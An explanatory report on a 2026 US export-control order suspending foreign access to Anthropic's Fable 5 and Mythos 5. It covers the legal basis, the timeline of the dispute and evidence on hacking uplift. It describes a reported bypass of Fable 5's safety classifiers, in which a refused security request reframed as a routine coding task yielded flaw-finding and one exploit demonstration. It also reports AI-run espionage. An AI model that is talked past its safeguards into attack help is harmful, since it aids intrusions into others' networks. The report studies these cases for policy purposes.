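# Government restrictions on foreign access to frontier AI models: legal authority, trusted partners and published criteria

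## What a government can restrict, and by what means

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, including Americans. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

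Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best of these models can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. This ability can help a hospital's security team protect its network, but it can also help a foreign intelligence service break into it. Governments therefore want to keep the best models from adversaries while allies, customers and foreign-born researchers continue to use them. The main American tool for this is export control, a body of law that developed around physical goods and files that cross a border.

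A model that answers questions over the internet fits that law awkwardly. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, the government-relations strategist Joseph Hoefer (2026) asked what the export is when anyone can call a model from anywhere at any time. At least four things could count as the export, and different parties hold them.

### Weights, access, outputs and staff

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. A restriction on weights stops the developer from sending a copy to a foreign customer who wants to run the model on its own computers. This is useful if the customer is hostile, because nobody can recall a copy or switch it off. But the restriction doesn't affect ordinary users, who use the model remotely.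 In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called weights the cleanest fit for export law but noted that they never leave the developer's servers during remote use.

The United States has had a control of this kind on paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed model weights from the control list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology.) This kind of control was always poorly suited to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can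 download. The export regulations exclude published information and software, under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on their scope. Even without that exclusion, it is unclear who would receive an order, since thousands of people already have the file.

Remote access means using a model through a website or a programming interface while its weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore enforce a restriction quickly by ending that use. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company withdrew both models within hours. This control is also imprecise. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing. A user who loses access keeps every answer already received, which matters if the user was collecting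 answers to train a copy of the model (distillation). Lawyers dispute whether giving someone remote access is an export.

"Remote access" can be confusing because it also refers to using advanced chips in data centres outside the restricted countries, which is what BIS (2026) meant when it announced a rule on "remote access" in November. A Chinese company that rents enough of those chips can train its own model, while one with an Anthropic account can only put questions to Anthropic's model. A rule against either kind of access doesn't restrict the other.

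A government could also restrict particular kinds of output, such as working attack code, while leaving the model available. The provider would filter out that material before it reached the user, who would keep anything that got through. Such a restriction would stop the dangerous help without affecting people who use the model for ordinary tasks such as translating a contract. Fable 5 was an attempt at roughly this. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes it as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

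A restriction on outputs can be defeated by a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its developer built it to refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that perfect resistance is probably beyond any provider today and somebody will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. If that is right, a restriction on outputs can make misuse rare or difficult, but a government that wants to make it impossible will end up restricting access to the model. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the June order, arguing that the case for banning all foreign access out of fear of certain outputs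 depends on whether the filters work.

A restriction on the developer's own foreign staff stops them from working on the model. These employees may work with weights, code and training methods that no customer sees, and they carry much of that knowledge in their heads. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* makes a long-standing argument for such controls, that nothing discloses sensitive know-how as effectively as working side by side in a laboratory. The argument against them is that developers often need these people. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could take away some of the researchers who would have to fix the flaws the government was worried about. Two weeks after the order, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

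The choice among these should depend on the threat a government is worried about. Restricting the export of weights makes sense against an adversary that wants its own copy of the model, but is useless against one that buys access to it under a false name.

### Who counts as foreign

Arguments about "foreign access" tend to conflate three groups: adversary governments and the companies that answer to them; allied governments and companies, many of them paying customers; and individual foreign nationals, some abroad and some working in the United States.

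Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in June that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a copy of the letter reported by Reuters (2026). The order nevertheless applied to every "foreign person". BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also includes foreign governments, international organisations, and companies not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. "Foreign national" means the same thing in these regulations.

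So the term "foreign person" covers both a Chinese intelligence service and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch helping Anthropic test its safeguards. It does not cover a Chinese citizen with a green card. Read literally, it also does not cover a subsidiary that a Chinese company has incorporated in Delaware. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 closes the subsidiary gap for chips by basing its restrictions on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

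Existing regulations make finer distinctions. BIS sorts countries into groups, including D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and A:5, for close partners. A foreign company that has permission to receive a controlled technology may generally share it with a regular employee who is a national only of A:5 countries, provided this happens inside one of those countries or the United States. Sharing it with employees with other nationalities is subject to further conditions, and one way to meet them is to screen the employee for substantive contacts with D:5 countries. Under the regulation, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". A control on a frontier model could use similar rules, though the June order did not.

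### How export control works

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

First, the item has to be under BIS's jurisdiction, or "subject to the EAR". Items are commodities, software and technology, where technology means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Nearly every item in the United States qualifies, as does nearly every item of American origin elsewhere, apart from exclusions such as published material. But BIS warns in the same chapter that jurisdiction does not by itself mean anyone needs permission.

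Second, the item must be subject to a licence requirement, a provision that bars sending it to a given destination or user, or for a given use, without BIS's permission. Third, the exporter can apply for a licence, use a licence exception (a standing permission with conditions attached), or drop the deal. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, then refuses the application 45 days after the letter's date unless the applicant gives a reason against refusal that BIS accepts.

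For example, BIS has jurisdiction over an advanced AI chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia because the chip is of American origin. Since November 2026 a sale to Malaysia has needed a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to forbidden users. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts sales to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, if the exporter reports the sale.

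Export controls also cover some disclosures inside the United States. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Releasing technology or code means revealing it, either by letting the person inspect it or by discussing it with them.

If a Canadian engineer works in San Francisco on a temporary visa and a colleague shows her controlled source code, US law treats this as an export to Canada by their employer, known as a deemed export. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the code to Canada. The rule for Canada applies even if she was born in India and became Canadian later, because BIS generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Once she has a green card, the deemed export rules no longer apply to her.

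A Canadian engineer can get access to most technology much more easily than an Iranian one. But the June order required a licence for every destination in the world, so Canada faced the same restriction as China.

### A rule, a letter or a request

A government that has decided what to restrict, and for whom, still has to tell somebody. It has three ways of doing so.

A published rule gives public notice and binds everyone who deals in the item, and companies, Congress and the courts can scrutinize its text. A letter to one company notifies and binds only that company. It has the same legal force as a rule, but it is hard for outsiders to review because the government does not normally publish it. An informal request has no legal force and may give no public notice. It also leaves a court with little to review, since the government can always say the company agreed.

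A government can publish a rule and still act quickly. BIS put its chip rule on public display on 16 November 2026 and brought it into force three days later. Companies then had 60 days to comment, but had to comply in the meantime.

These are called "is informed" letters because the recipient "is informed" that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. In guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explained that ignoring one carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and they often come before a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, but it covered most of the world's population,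 whereas the usual letter names specific counterparties.

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied and described the arrangement as voluntary. When the wider release came in July, a White House official disputed that the administration had given any "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official is probably right as a matter of law, but OpenAI's chief executive had discussed the model in June with Lutnick, who had signed the order to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

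BIS itself can put pressure on companies without issuing an order. Its 2024 guidance describes requests to look out for a suspicious buyer, and "red flag" letters warning that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. Neither creates a new licence requirement. But if a company proceeds without resolving the warning and without a licence, BIS will count that against it in any later enforcement case. A company that volunteers information in response to a request earns credit, even in a case about something else.

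## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June, officials told Anthropic by phone to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and when the company didn't, Commerce sent its letter. Both sides agree on these events but disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's strongest model to find and fix software flaws. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports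 that a small group of Glasswing partners had been using a preview of Mythos for two months.

Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block some requests it thought were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them should still reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that Fable 5 blocked too much. In the dispute, Anthropic argues that the reported bypass got into this margin but not past it.

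The government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic told officials the release date several times and nobody objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself makes the stronger claim that it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). No named official has confirmed either account. One anonymous official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak.

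### Thursday and Friday

About two weeks before the order, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House told Axios that the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that it was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had not needed the threat to end its access.

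On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The complaint was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. In most accounts, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Financial Times, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported instead that Jassy had talked about frontier models in general.

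*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico story, gives the fullest account of that Friday. It relies mostly on anonymous officials and people close to the company. It cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, which would mean the government approached Amazon first.

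Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross were among the senior officials who met that morning. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. He joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was specific and didn't carry the risk of a jailbreak that removed every safeguard. Cairncross and Bessent didn't accept this. Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision".

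An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account of that afternoon, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### What the letter required

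Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individually validated licence, which BIS grants for particular transactions, before any export, re-export or transfer of either model. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the order. It explicitly included deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco.

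Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving green-card holders and refugees, so some early reports slightly overstated the restriction when they said it limited the models to US citizens. But the phrase "any destination worldwide" could cover even a US citizen who used Fable 5 from London, if remote use counts as an export.

In practice none of these distinctions mattered, because Anthropic shut out everyone. Lutnick seems to have expected this. When he and Amodei spoke that evening, Amodei said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If that is accurate, the government used a restriction on foreigners to recall a product from Americans as well. The order is also a poor test of how well a restriction on foreign access can work, since nobody tried to block only foreigners.

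Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn. The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

In the letter, Lutnick named a danger, use by foreign military intelligence, and cited two legal powers, but he gave no evidence connecting either model to that danger. Among the reporters who saw the letter, Reuters emphasised the danger, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

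Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They wanted to know what criteria Commerce would use to end the restriction and who in the administration would decide.

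Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done this analysis, Kessler said the job belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

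### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who still spoke for the administration's position, set out its case on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, Tom's Hardware reported. He said the bypass was serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks said the administration would lift the control once Anthropic fixed the problem.

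Anthropic wrote on the night of the order that a tester had found a narrow way to make Fable 5 identify a few software flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said she was apparently the only outside expert who had. Anthropic gave her the copy, though she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). By her account, Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as an ordinary programming task. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. She thought the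 model was working as intended for people who defend software.

Her account supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass was narrow. It also supports the government on a smaller point, that the safeguards were supposed to block this request and rewording it got past them. Anthropic accepted this at the end of June, when it called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards should have stopped out of caution.

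The claim that the flaws were already known also holds up. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, according to a passage from Moussouris that thezvi quotes. So the experiment didn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in a real system. But Anthropic's first statement omitted that, in one case, the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company disclosed this on 30 June. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns had already said that those concerns centred on such demonstrations, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams routinely write such code to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can also use it.

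Most of the evidence that other models could do the same comes from Anthropic. It reported that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's best models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories came from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Adobe, so the letter is outside support. But if Moussouris is right that no other outsider had read Amazon's report, the signatories couldn't have checked the specific result, and their letter supports only a general claim about what models can do.

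The government has a better argument than Sacks's. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters on top, so a gap in the filters might let through abilities that no other public model has, even if Amazon's researchers extracted only something ordinary. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could do the tasks in Amazon's report.

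thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak at all, suggested testing this on real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that other models could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using the bypass on Fable 5, and others would try with rival models. If Fable 5 did no better, the government's worry about this bypass would be mostly wrong. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't settle the question.

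The government hasn't published evidence that would settle it either. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt that they had "proof", but didn't say what the agency had concluded. Anthropic says that CAISI, the body that Kessler pointed to, tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's account, and CAISI may have formed this view only after the order. Even strong safeguards can be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Still, CAISI's reported view is awkward for the government, which had argued that the original safeguards had failed.

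Part of the claim that Anthropic refused to act is that it did not withdraw the models when officials told it to. The sequence of events supports this, even in the company's own account. thezvi, who sides with Anthropic on nearly everything else, thinks it should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued.

Whether Anthropic refused to *fix* the problem is much less clear. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Officials described hours of begging, while a person close to Anthropic said there was only a deadline. Nobody has released a recording or notes of the calls. But 90 minutes is too short to train and test a new classifier, so Anthropic could comply in that time only by withdrawing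 the models.

The day after the order, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different explanation. A source said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. The story may be a garbled version of the earlier argument over the telecoms company, and Sacks didn't rely on it. It would fit the letter's language about military intelligence better than a jailbreak does, but it rests on one anonymous source.

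### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", but the company sought exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models in February, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. Some accounts treat the order and the designation as a single action. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the designation required the military to stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts.

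Because of this history, some people saw the June order as retaliation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, as Rozenshtein noted. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

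Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which also suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although this was a request and Anthropic had received an order. There is no direct evidence that the order was revenge, but officials did say that Anthropic's manner affected how they treated it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. By that account, a more deferential company with the same model and the same bypass could have avoided export controls.

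### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily after that. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies but didn't get one, according to a post that thezvi quotes. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had used Fable 5, sued to have the order thrown out (The Next Web, 2026). On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable 5.

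Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, and said that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word here, because the administration's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

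Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters account. The company would look for security risks and deal with them proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

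Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane quotes this clause in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and points out that Lutnick defined neither condition. He promised no notice, hearing or appeal before a new restriction, and the detailed terms of the commitments are not public. This leaves Anthropic in a weak position if it disagrees with officials again, since they can decide for themselves whether it has kept its commitments.

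Anthropic published its own, longer list of what it would do:

- It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.
- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It would tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
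- It would set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing and research.

The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passed the blocked ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted something like this in mid-June, when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that the classifier could block the technique, contrary to her prediction, but she was right about the side effect.

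Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale measures how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure. It would now score high on the last because newspapers have printed it. Officials and the company had no such scale on 12 June, so when one side said "serious" and the other said "narrow", they may have been judging different things.

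Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. The company was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners, even though Commerce no longer required a licence for any of them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) was therefore not quite right to say that both models were available to their respective users, as they had been before the order.

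Relations then improved quickly. In September a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, and he answered, "We trust Anthropic," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He explained that the company had "done what we asked".

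## What adversaries gain from access, and how long a restriction can help

The danger in Lutnick's letter is that foreign military intelligence will use frontier models. Officials also worry that hackers will use them to break into networks and that rival laboratories will copy them. The public evidence is strongest for hacking, because government testers have measured it.

### Hacking

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it is usually only the start of an attack. Taking over a whole company takes many more steps, since the first computer attackers reach is rarely the one they want. The core of the security case for restricting access is that if a model can do all of this unattended, a hostile government no longer needs a skilled person for every target.

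In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker can take over the network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

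A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easy targets in some ways. AISI gave the model access to them at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

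Tests of newer models have partly answered that question. AISI later built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never solved it. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so members of the public using OpenAI's models shouldn't expect the same help.

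What adversaries gain also depends on which part of an attack the models have got better at. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) expresses less confidence that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to the search, so the organisations may simply have looked harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An adversary with Mythos would probably gain more in turning known flaws into working attacks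 than in discovering new ones.

### Military intelligence

A military intelligence service could use a model to hack, translate intercepted messages, sort stolen documents and write its own software. Most of these tasks look like ordinary office work, so a filter designed to catch attack code would not block them. Concern about military intelligence is therefore a better reason to restrict who can use a model than to restrict what it will answer.

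The public evidence is thin and again mostly concerns hacking. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 and described as almost entirely AI-run. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. These cases make state use of AI for spying hard to dismiss, but they don't show how much an intelligence service gains from the newest American model in particular.

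A spy agency also has a reason to avoid that model, because using it remotely means sending questions to an American company that reports malicious activity to the US government. The agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to the developer. For secret material, many agencies would presumably accept a somewhat weaker model to keep that privacy. Lutnick's worry is more convincing for hacking and for unclassified work, where the agency has less to hide or can work through a front company.

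### Distillation

In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival never gets the original model's weights, but it can acquire some of the model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop, and it keeps them after it loses access. If the rival then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without the original developer's safeguards.

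Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is possible, but the dates leave little time. Fable 5 was available for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had other access to the model, it had less than three weeks in total to collect the outputs, and little time to train on the later ones.

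The closest thing to an independent check is a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

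According to The Decoder, these results lend support to the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. One might expect that pattern if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, but one would also expect it if Moonshot had put less work into hacking. The testers measured what Kimi K3 could do, which is weak evidence of where it learned to do it. Account records tying the queries to Moonshot would be much better evidence.

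If the accusation is right, output filters have a second use, since a rival can't copy answers that the model refuses to give.

### What an adversary could get elsewhere

Restricting a model helps only to the extent that adversaries can't get the same ability elsewhere. A model's marginal uplift is the ability it adds over the best alternative. For example, if Mythos Preview completes an attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a free model completes it in 1 of 10, denying Mythos Preview to a hacker reduces the hacker's success rate from 6 in 10 to 1 in 10, because the hacker can still use the free model.

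The alternatives include other American companies' models and closed Chinese ones, but open-weight models matter most because nobody can withdraw them. Several groups have measured how far they trail the closed frontier. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

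The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5 on the day Fable 5 launched. So by December anyone could download an American model with about the same general ability as the one the government had pulled in June.

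Raschka's estimate of three months is more relevant to an intelligence service that wants documents translated and sorted, while Barry's six to seven months is more relevant to hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap for hacking at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks of various abilities, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

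### How long a restriction lasts

If open-weight models stay six and a half months (about 198 days) behind, an adversary can download an equivalent of a new model after roughly that long, even if the US government restricts the model on the day of its release and nobody evades the restriction. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about 9% of those 198 days.

This estimate can now be compared with the actual figure for Mythos 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later, on 4 November. The two perform comparably on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in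 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that Mythos 5 no longer has a large lead. By this measure the head start was about five months, and 18 days was 12% of it.

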